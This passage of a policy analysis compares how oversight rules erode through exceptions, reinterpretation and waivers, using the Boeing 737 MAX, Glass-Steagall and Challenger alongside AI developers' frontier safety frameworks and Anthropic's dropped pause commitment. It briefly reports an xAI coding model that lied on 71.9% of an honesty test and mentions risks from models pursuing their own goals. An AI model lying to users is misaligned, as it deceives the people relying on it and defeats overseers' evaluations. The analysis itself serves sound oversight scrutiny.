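The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020, after an eighteen-month investigation. The report found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four members of the certification unit knew about the test, and the investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013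 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A member of the unit went along with this. When Boeing surveyed the unit in 2016, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

The FAA kept full authority to reject the design. But the people best placed to identify reasons to reject it worked for Boeing, and the agency made its decision without some of the information they had.

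Delegation doesn't explain everything the investigators found. FAA managers also overruled the agency's own specialists, for instance over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, and delegates had no power to make them do that. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical of the system, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and that certifying the MAX as a wholly new aircraft would not necessarily have brought stricter scrutiny.

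The layer is also hard to remove. The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation and in December 2020 added rules that require the FAA to approve individual members of these units and bar companies from interfering with their work.

### Competitor clauses

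AI developers apply their own safety frameworks, so they have no regulator's work to take over. The layer they have added is more often an exception, most importantly the competitor clause. If a rival has released a model without safeguards that helps novices make a pathogen, a careful developer that blocks the same requests loses customers and stops few attackers, who can use the rival's model. The careful developer would therefore like permission, agreed in advance, to drop a safeguard that protects hardly anyone.

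Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a High or Critical capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back that up.

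Google DeepMind's clause, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, is much looser. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether organisations "across the field adopt similar protocols". The clause does not require the company to announce a change, and it sets no minimum.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which the company has since replaced, built the comparison with rivals' models into the threshold instead of adding a separate exception. A model reached the highest threshold, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would not reach that threshold, and Meta would not have had to relax its commitment or announce a change to continue development.

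Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version 3.0 that took effect in February, works from the other end. The usual competitor clause starts from a strong safeguard and sets out when the developer may drop it. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy starts from what the company plans to do anyway and lists circumstances in which it will do more. Two of these involve "highly capable" models, roughly those able to double the pace of AI progress:

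- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until it matches them.

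Anthropic makes a weaker promise for cases where a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. It will make "a significant effort" to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

### A toy case with three laboratories

Suppose three labs sell equally capable models. On a scale from 0 to 3, the safeguards at Labs A and B score 3, and those at Lab C score 1. Each lab has promised to keep its current level, except that it may match its least careful rival. For both A and B that rival is C, so both may drop to 1. If they do, all three labs will be at 1, and none will have broken or amended its promise.

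The labs can also get stuck there. Even if C, which started the decline, moves up to 2, A and B each have a valid excuse to stay at 1 because they can point to each other.

The real clauses would lead to different results for a careful lab that started at 3:

| Policy | What limits the fall | Where the lab may end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | It must stay above the rival it cites, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and announce the change | 2, or just above 1 if safeguards come in finer steps |
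| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Nothing in the clause | Anywhere |
| Meta, February 2025 | Nothing at the highest threshold, once a rival's model enables the same scenario | Anywhere, unless a lower threshold still applies |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | A separate promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Existing protections stay at 3, but stronger ones for later models are optional |

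OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival matters most. It prevents the lab from having the weakest safeguards and breaks the deadlock, because A and B cannot each be more protective than the other. Its weakness is that OpenAI compares the safeguards itself, and much of the evidence about a rival's safeguards is private.

The condition about overall risk could be just as strong, depending on how a lab calculates that risk. In an invented example, an attacker tries all three models and gets past level 3 safeguards 1% of the time, level 2 safeguards 5% of the time and level 1 safeguards 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success at the starting levels is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80), or about 22%. If A drops to level 2, the chance rises to 25%. If B follows, it rises to 28%, and if both drop to level 1, it reaches 49%. A lab that looks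 only at its own step to level 2 sees an increase of about three percentage points and may well decide it is not meaningful.

If any trick that defeats A's safeguards would also defeat C's, the attacker gains nothing from A's relaxation and the original argument for the clause holds. Whether it holds depends on how often the safeguards fail together, and the developer that wants the exception would be making that estimate.

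Under Anthropic's clause, one careless lab can make both promises to delay stop applying. With C at 1, not all competitors have strong safeguards, and since the three models are equally capable, Anthropic has no lead. Anthropic would still need to try to keep up with B's safeguards. The clause is a reasonable response to a real problem, but it makes Anthropic's conditional promises strongest when its rivals are either well behind or already careful.

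### How Anthropic's pause commitment ended

Anthropic publishes its old policies alongside the current one, so readers can trace how exceptions built up around its best-known promise. Version 1.0, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme committed it to "pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back new ones, if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a similar sentence, in which the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

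Anthropic's RSP had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, trace it to a narrow provision for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

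This was layering because the pause commitment stayed in the policy while a footnote changed when it would apply. Anthropic's changelog describes the most notable changes in version 2.0, but the wider exception is not among them.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company was building models at the level below. Anthropic said the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be a more sensible way to plan, but a pause needs a defined threshold to trigger it, and Anthropic no longer had a deadline for defining the next one. Version 2.2 followed in May and narrowed a security requirement.

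On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pause commitment. It also stopped describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Some of Anthropic's requirements for itself became recommendations for the industry, and the company said it could not promise to follow them alone.

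Removing the pause was open displacement, though the document kept its name. Anthropic replaced the rule with others, dated the change and published its reasons. The announcement of the new version was somewhat less open, referring to "more realistic unilateral commitments" without using the word "pause". Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct and called the move away from implied pause commitments the biggest change in version 3.

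### What Anthropic added

A table lists Anthropic's recommendations to the industry next to its own plans, so readers can see the gap between them. For models that could help well-resourced teams make new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more dangerous. This would probably require security good enough to resist theft by state-level attackers. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones over a wider range of uses, along with policy advice to governments.

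Risk Reports are a larger addition. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, it must assess the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. But Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still carry on, whereas under the earlier policy unacceptable risk was supposed to make it stop.

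The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". It does seem to have some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The result is useful, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself.

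Version 3.0 required external review only when a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and the public version was "significantly redacted", meaning that an outsider could not properly judge Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or trustees decide whether a report meets that description. In February, Anthropic (2026) said none of its models required external review yet, though it was already running pilots.

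Later versions tightened some of these rules and loosened others. In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers, so the trigger no longer depends entirely on management. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to give fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must receive them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The same version requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report.

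Version 3.4 also settled whether "highly capable" covers a case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition seems defensible for that purpose, but the same term controls the automatic external review and both promises to delay in Appendix A, so several safeguards now depend on one judgement about the pace of research.

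### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to the world depends on every leading developer. It argues that if one pauses and the rest don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

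Anthropic also found faults in the design of the old policy. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had also moved slowly, especially the US government, where the emphasis had shifted to competitiveness. Some safeguards required at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

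Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Doing so would have been a much better example of hollowing out than what Anthropic did, because the pause would have stayed in the text but never applied.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They add that under the old rules, Anthropic had a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because admitting that it had might have forced a very costly response. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

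They see three options Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the competitor exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own model added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

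They still have substantial concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and a frank Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies may copy the retreat without the transparency. In their view, Anthropic could have made easy unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. If it believes that only regulation can solve the problem, they think it should campaign harder for regulation. Most of the new measures also depend on Anthropic's own reporting.

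One reason they worry less is that they already doubted Anthropic would pause, partly because the exception had always made the promise conditional. The 2024 footnote therefore helped make the 2026 removal look like a small loss.

### The critics' case

Some of the sharpest critics agreed that the old policy was unworkable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance, and that almost nobody wants the company to pause only because it once said it would. He objects that Anthropic made a promise, benefited when people relied on it, and then broke it.

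Much of the evidence is what employees said. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic staff described the policy more than a dozen times as binding them to a mast, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. When one commenter complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, the company's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the commenter can't have read the document. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Mowshowitz still asks why staff talked this way if the commitment was so easy to revise.

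According to Habryka, Karnofsky had always described the policy in more modest terms. That makes deliberate deceit by the company harder to establish. It also suggests that people at Anthropic did not agree on what their employer had promised, and that outsiders could have heard different commitments depending on which employee they asked.

Mowshowitz connects this to an earlier disappointment. Many people had understood Anthropic to say that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made major life decisions on that basis. Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world, and people who complained were told that it had never strictly promised otherwise. After two such episodes, Mowshowitz treats any new commitment as a statement of intent. If others do the same, laboratories will find it harder to coordinate, since that depends on believing each other's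 promises.

The old exception applied when a rival was already creating the danger and Anthropic would add only a little. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy lets Anthropic be first across a dangerous threshold unless others have agreed to hold back. Appendix A partly addresses this by restoring the duty to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead. But Anthropic must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and in a close race that evidence would seldom exist.

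Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026 and was working out which firm commitments had the most leverage. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with which ones to make. That objection is hard to answer for any policy that a company can amend on its own.

### Pause pledges at other companies

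In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents on nine companies until 3 June and sent each company a survey. Five returned it. The institute sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Five reviewers are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode.

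The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. It also keeps individual grades confidential, and the most quotable line, that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board", is one reviewer's opinion. But OpenAI and Anthropic both state their competitor conditions in their own published texts. The finding's main drawback is that it groups different kinds of change together, since OpenAI added an exception while Anthropic removed a commitment outright.

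Anthropic's safety framework still got the best grade, a B-minus, and the reviewers praised its detailed definitions, thresholds and accountability measures. A company can evidently make its framework more thorough while dropping its strongest promise.

The companies' newer statements about pausing have similar conditions. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if several well-resourced developers in different countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to pause first. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

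### A delay without a commitment

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him describing other recent delays, including a pause in general releases while Anthropic improved the filters that detect misuse.

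Nothing public suggests that Appendix A required any of this. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.1 added that the company would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. The delay is therefore a discretionary decision that the policy permits.

Anthropic's six-week pause is some evidence against the gloomier predictions, because the company had no binding duty to pause. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks probably falls short of that, and investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Outside pressure may have contributed to the pause. More than 100 protesters had gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had just declared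 that it was not a safe laboratory.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues for slowing down through legislation. One of its proposals is that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, and Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

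## Conversion: new readings and waivers when a rule starts to bind

Someone with authority to interpret a rule can relax it without changing its text, whereas an exception such as the competitor clause has to appear in the policy's text, where critics can find it.

The process usually starts with a term that sensible people could read in more than one way. For years the choice between readings may not matter. Then the usual reading would harm someone's business, such as by postponing a launch or ending a product line. Whoever has authority to interpret the term adopts a reading that avoids the harm, and gives reasons for it. The next applicant cites that decision, and the new reading becomes the starting point for further reinterpretation.

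Mahoney and Thelen give the example of a short clause in the US Constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Its wording has stayed the same, but reformers relied on it for labour rights in the New Deal and for civil rights laws in the 1960s, and since the 1990s conservative judges have read it more narrowly to limit what Congress can do. A new reading weakens an oversight commitment only if the earlier one would have required a different action, which is hard to establish in several of the AI cases.

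### Glass-Steagall and "engaged principally"

After the crash of 1929, Congress tried to separate ordinary banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite securities by buying a new issue and reselling it to the public. It used four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, which are usually called the Glass-Steagall Act. Section 16 let banks themselves underwrite government bonds but few other securities. Section 20 barred a bank in the Federal Reserve System from having an affiliate (a sister company) "engaged principally" in underwriting or selling securities, but Congress did not define "engaged principally."

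By the 1970s the separation had become expensive for banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*, inflation pushed market interest rates above the legal caps on what banks could pay depositors, who moved their savings into money market funds. Large companies began selling short-term debt, known as commercial paper, to investors instead of taking bank loans. Banks asked their regulators for permission to follow their customers into the securities business.

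The Supreme Court had made such requests easier to grant in 1971, even though it ruled against the regulator. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, had let them offer funds much like mutual funds without explaining how this complied with Glass-Steagall. The Court therefore interpreted the statute itself and ruled against the funds, but it added that courts should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable interpretation. Regulators began to attach long legal opinions to their approvals, and the courts mostly accepted them.

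On 30 April 1987 the Federal Reserve Board allowed Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust to underwrite commercial paper, mortgage-backed securities and some municipal bonds through subsidiaries. Its order, published in *Legal Developments* (1987), depends on two readings of section 20.

One concerns the phrase "engaged principally". The banks argued that a firm is engaged principally in an activity only if the activity makes up more than half of its business or is its largest single line. The Board chose a stricter reading, under which any substantial activity counts, partly because the banks' reading would let them join with the country's largest investment banks, which Congress had written section 20 to prevent.

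The other reading helped the banks more. The Board decided that "securities" in section 20 excluded those that banks could underwrite themselves, mainly government bonds. The three subsidiaries already worked entirely in government securities, under approvals that the Board had been granting since 1978 and that the securities industry had never challenged in court. Because none of this business counted under the Board's reading, a firm that dealt only in securities could add a little commercial paper and still not be engaged principally in securities.

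The vote was three to two. Chairman Paul Volcker and Governor Wayne Angell dissented. They thought the new business was good policy but believed the plain words of the statute forbade it, since the subsidiaries would be "wholly engaged" in securities. They urged Congress to change the law. Senator Proxmire (1987), who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had written to Volcker in January that the Board had no authority to approve the applications.

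The Board judged that an activity was not substantial if it brought in no more than 5% to 10% of a subsidiary's gross revenue, and it started with a 5% limit out of caution. It recognised that a bank could move government bond business into the subsidiary to raise its total revenue, and so raise the amount that 5% allowed. It therefore also capped the subsidiary at 5% of the market for each type of security.

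The securities firms' trade association sued, and so did the banks, which wanted looser limits. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit ruled mostly for the Board. The judges asked only whether the Board's reading was reasonable. They called the Board's 120-page opinion deficient for failing to examine section 32, a companion provision with the same key language, but accepted the reading anyway. They struck down only the market-share limit, because they thought Congress had been worried about the solvency of banks and the limit gave it no further protection. The Board lost its main safeguard against padding as a result. Congress froze new approvals until March 1988 and then let the freeze lapse.

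The revenue limit rose twice after that. If a subsidiary has E dollars of revenue from permitted business and the limit is a share s of the total, it can earn up to E × s/(1 − s) from restricted securities. For a subsidiary with $900 million of permitted revenue, the limits work out like this:

| Limit in force from | Share of total revenue | Most it can earn from restricted securities |
|---|---|---|
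| 1987 | 5% | $47 million |
| 1989 | 10% | $100 million |
| March 1997 | 25% | $300 million |

The share grew fivefold, but the allowance grew more than sixfold, because the new revenue also counts toward the total. The Board loosened other terms too. In 1989 it let some subsidiaries underwrite corporate bonds and shares as well. In 1993 it let them adjust their figures for changes in interest rates, and in 1996 it decided that interest on most investment-grade debt counted as permitted revenue.

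The Federal Reserve Board announced the last increase in December 1996, in *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996). The Board still read "engaged principally" as any substantial activity, but it had changed its view of how much was substantial. It argued in part that the old limit had become stricter in practice. Shares and risky bonds bring higher underwriting fees than commercial paper, and competition had cut brokerage commissions, so a subsidiary could do as much underwriting as in 1987 and report a higher percentage of its revenue from it. Eight of the 42 comments opposed the increase, but none of the eight disputed this analysis.

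Those changes justified some increase. The Board based the 25% figure on its judgement that an activity is not substantial if three-quarters of the firm's business lies elsewhere. It also noted that New York's banking regulator had used the same figure for a similar state law. Securities firms objected that banks could now join with the largest investment banks. The Board had treated that outcome as a reason to reject a reading in 1987, but in 1996 it replied that the relevant comparison was with the securities firms of the 1920s and 1930s. It also doubted that the big investment banks it had checked would meet the new limit.

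The trade association also argued, more shrewdly, that banks would have little reason to support a new law once the Board had given them much of what they wanted from one. The Board answered that it had put off its review for years, hoping Congress would act.

Interpretation had limits. The Board refused requests for a limit of 33% or 50%, and in 1996 it acted against Swiss Bank Corporation for breaking the existing one. When Citicorp announced in 1998 that it would merge with the insurer Travelers, existing regulations did not allow the merger, and the companies were counting on Congress to change the law. Mahon, in *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)*, counts 51 of the special subsidiaries by 2000. Congress had repealed sections 20 and 32 in November 1999 but kept sections 16 and 21, so a bank still cannot underwrite most securities itself.

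A rule can hollow out without leaving the public worse off, and it is unclear whether the separation was worth keeping. The Federal Reserve Board cited studies in which securities underwritten by banks' affiliates before 1933 performed at least as well as those underwritten by independent firms. The Congressional Research Service finds the historical and international evidence on financial stability inconclusive.

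### The waivers before Challenger

A waiver suspends a rule on one occasion without changing its meaning. If an official grants a waiver every time the rule would bind, the effect is the same as a new reading.

NASA's space shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments, with pairs of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. In December 1982 NASA reclassified these seals as Criticality 1, meaning they had no reliable backup and a failure could destroy the shuttle. The programme then needed a waiver to keep flying, and a senior official signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other managers later said the waiver was signed so that launch could go ahead, but the official denied this.

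In February 1984 a shuttle came back with eroded O-rings. Engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Based on that margin of 0.005 inches, they recorded that the problem did not constrain future launches. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

Worse damage turned up in mid-1985. The secondary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded, which meant the primary ring had failed. In July NASA placed a launch constraint on all later flights. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, from the official inquiry known as the Rogers Commission, found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center, had imposed the constraint and then waived it six times in a row.

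The first had a technical reason. According to an entry in the problem log, which the Rogers Commission examined at a hearing, a pressure test confirmed the position of the secondary ring. But the test contributed to the problem by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through in jets. The commission found that when NASA doubled the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56%, and after another doubling it reached 88%. Mulloy and engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, knew about the connection.

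Five of the six flights under waiver showed heat damage, erosion or escaping gas at the joints. All six landed safely, which made the next waiver easier to justify. The joints on those flights were at 58°F or warmer at launch. Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Without the waivers, the constraint would have kept the shuttle on the ground until NASA had dealt with the problem, so the rule as originally written clearly required a different action. The constraint's link to the accident is a little less direct, because it arose from damage to a nozzle joint, while Challenger was destroyed by the failure of a joint between booster segments.

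The Commission put much of the blame on communication. The senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found nothing about the O-rings in several inches of paperwork for the flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different conclusion. She had set out to study the launch as a case of misconduct, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of picking the three most controversial rule violations to examine in depth. She decided that the managers had in fact been following NASA's rules, which allowed waivers. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. A group working on a risky technology gets a result outside what it predicted, studies it, and concludes that the risk is acceptable.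 That conclusion widens the group's idea of what is normal, so the next bad result seems like only a small departure, and nobody ever decides to take a large risk.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If bad news was not reaching senior managers, NASA could have required every waiver to go to them. But senior managers did hear about the 1984 erosion, along with the engineers' reasoning about the safety margin, and they approved the flight. This supports Vaughan's account and suggests that they might have accepted the later waivers too.

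NASA and the Federal Reserve also both relied on experience gained within the old limits. A run of safe flights in mild weather was weak evidence that launching on a freezing morning would be safe, and nine years of supervising subsidiaries under limits of 10% or less was weak evidence about the effects of a 25% limit.

### What counts as a release, and which models a limit covers

A safety rule usually starts to constrain an AI developer when a new model is ready. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Under the White House commitments of 2023, it had promised to publish a report for every significant new model it released to the public. Google explained that this release was "experimental", that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone with a free account could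 use the model. Google published a short report in mid-April.

On an ordinary reading, "public release" covers a model that anyone can use, so Google owed a report. But the commitment set no deadline, so Google could fairly say it was late rather than in breach. The delay still mattered, because a report is most useful to outsiders before millions of people start using the model.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026. Gallagher describes several such episodes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these policies. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning,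 compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done extra safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. If the extra evaluations were thorough, Google did what its framework required, since the promise Gallagher quotes is to evaluate, not to publish the results. But the spokesperson's first answer was poor, because a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance whichever model Deep Think runs on.

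The xAI case is less ambiguous. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI maintained that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. As Gallagher describes the rule, it had no such exception, so the original wording would have required xAI to hold the model back or make it more honest. xAI's view has some merit, since a test built around conversation may reveal little about a coding tool. But coding models often act with less supervision than chatbots, and a dishonest one could do more damage. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

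### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

A developer that writes its own policy can also change a definition outright. This is strictly an amendment rather than conversion, but it can have the same effect if the developer keeps the label.

Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, includes a security standard for protecting model weights against some kinds of attacker but not others. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, rather than only those who were both.

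| Kind of insider | Before 14 May 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sophisticated and working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |
| Sophisticated, acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Working for a state, not sophisticated | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Neither | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company described the amendment as a minor revision. In the company's favour, the amendment did not cancel the ASL-3 plans Anthropic had published in October 2024, which included a programme to detect insider threats and a rule that nobody could access the weights without other people's authorisation.

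The amendment made a practical difference only if Anthropic's defences were too weak against the insiders in the middle two rows. In that case, the old wording would have required better security before Anthropic could say it met the standard. Outsiders can't check whether the defences were adequate, because Anthropic keeps the sensitive details private. If they were adequate, it is hard to see why Anthropic needed the amendment the week before a major release.

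Anthropic had earlier adjusted a rule that it found hard to meet. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several cases where it had not followed it exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the revised policy extended the interval to six months. It had also replaced some of the specified test tasks with others. The old policy was unclear about whether this required a formal amendment, and the revised policy clarified the matter. In one area Anthropic had not designed tests with the safety margin that the old policy required, because its methods could not predict that far ahead.

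Anthropic disclosed all of this voluntarily, judged the risk minimal, and argued that longer intervals would prevent rushed tests. Each change is defensible. But one of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, and it granted that flexibility to itself.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 judgement

Another kind of reading concerns how much evidence a rule requires. Under the Anthropic policy in force at the start of 2026, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining what the company had done about them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it.

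Anthropic determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, relying mainly on its staff survey. It also acknowledged that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Similar doubts had led the company to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but it did not treat Opus 4.6 as over the threshold. The two decisions are consistent only if employees' opinions count as showing that a model is below a threshold, which was for Anthropic to decide.

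The decision probably reduced safety little. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That report covers much of what an affirmative case would have. Under a stricter reading, the policy itself would have required a similar document, whereas Anthropic wrote this one to keep a separate promise.

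The incentive is more worrying than the result. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky on the old policy's "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls under that pressure, but a series of reasonable calls can move a standard a long way if the pressure is always in the same direction, as it was at NASA.

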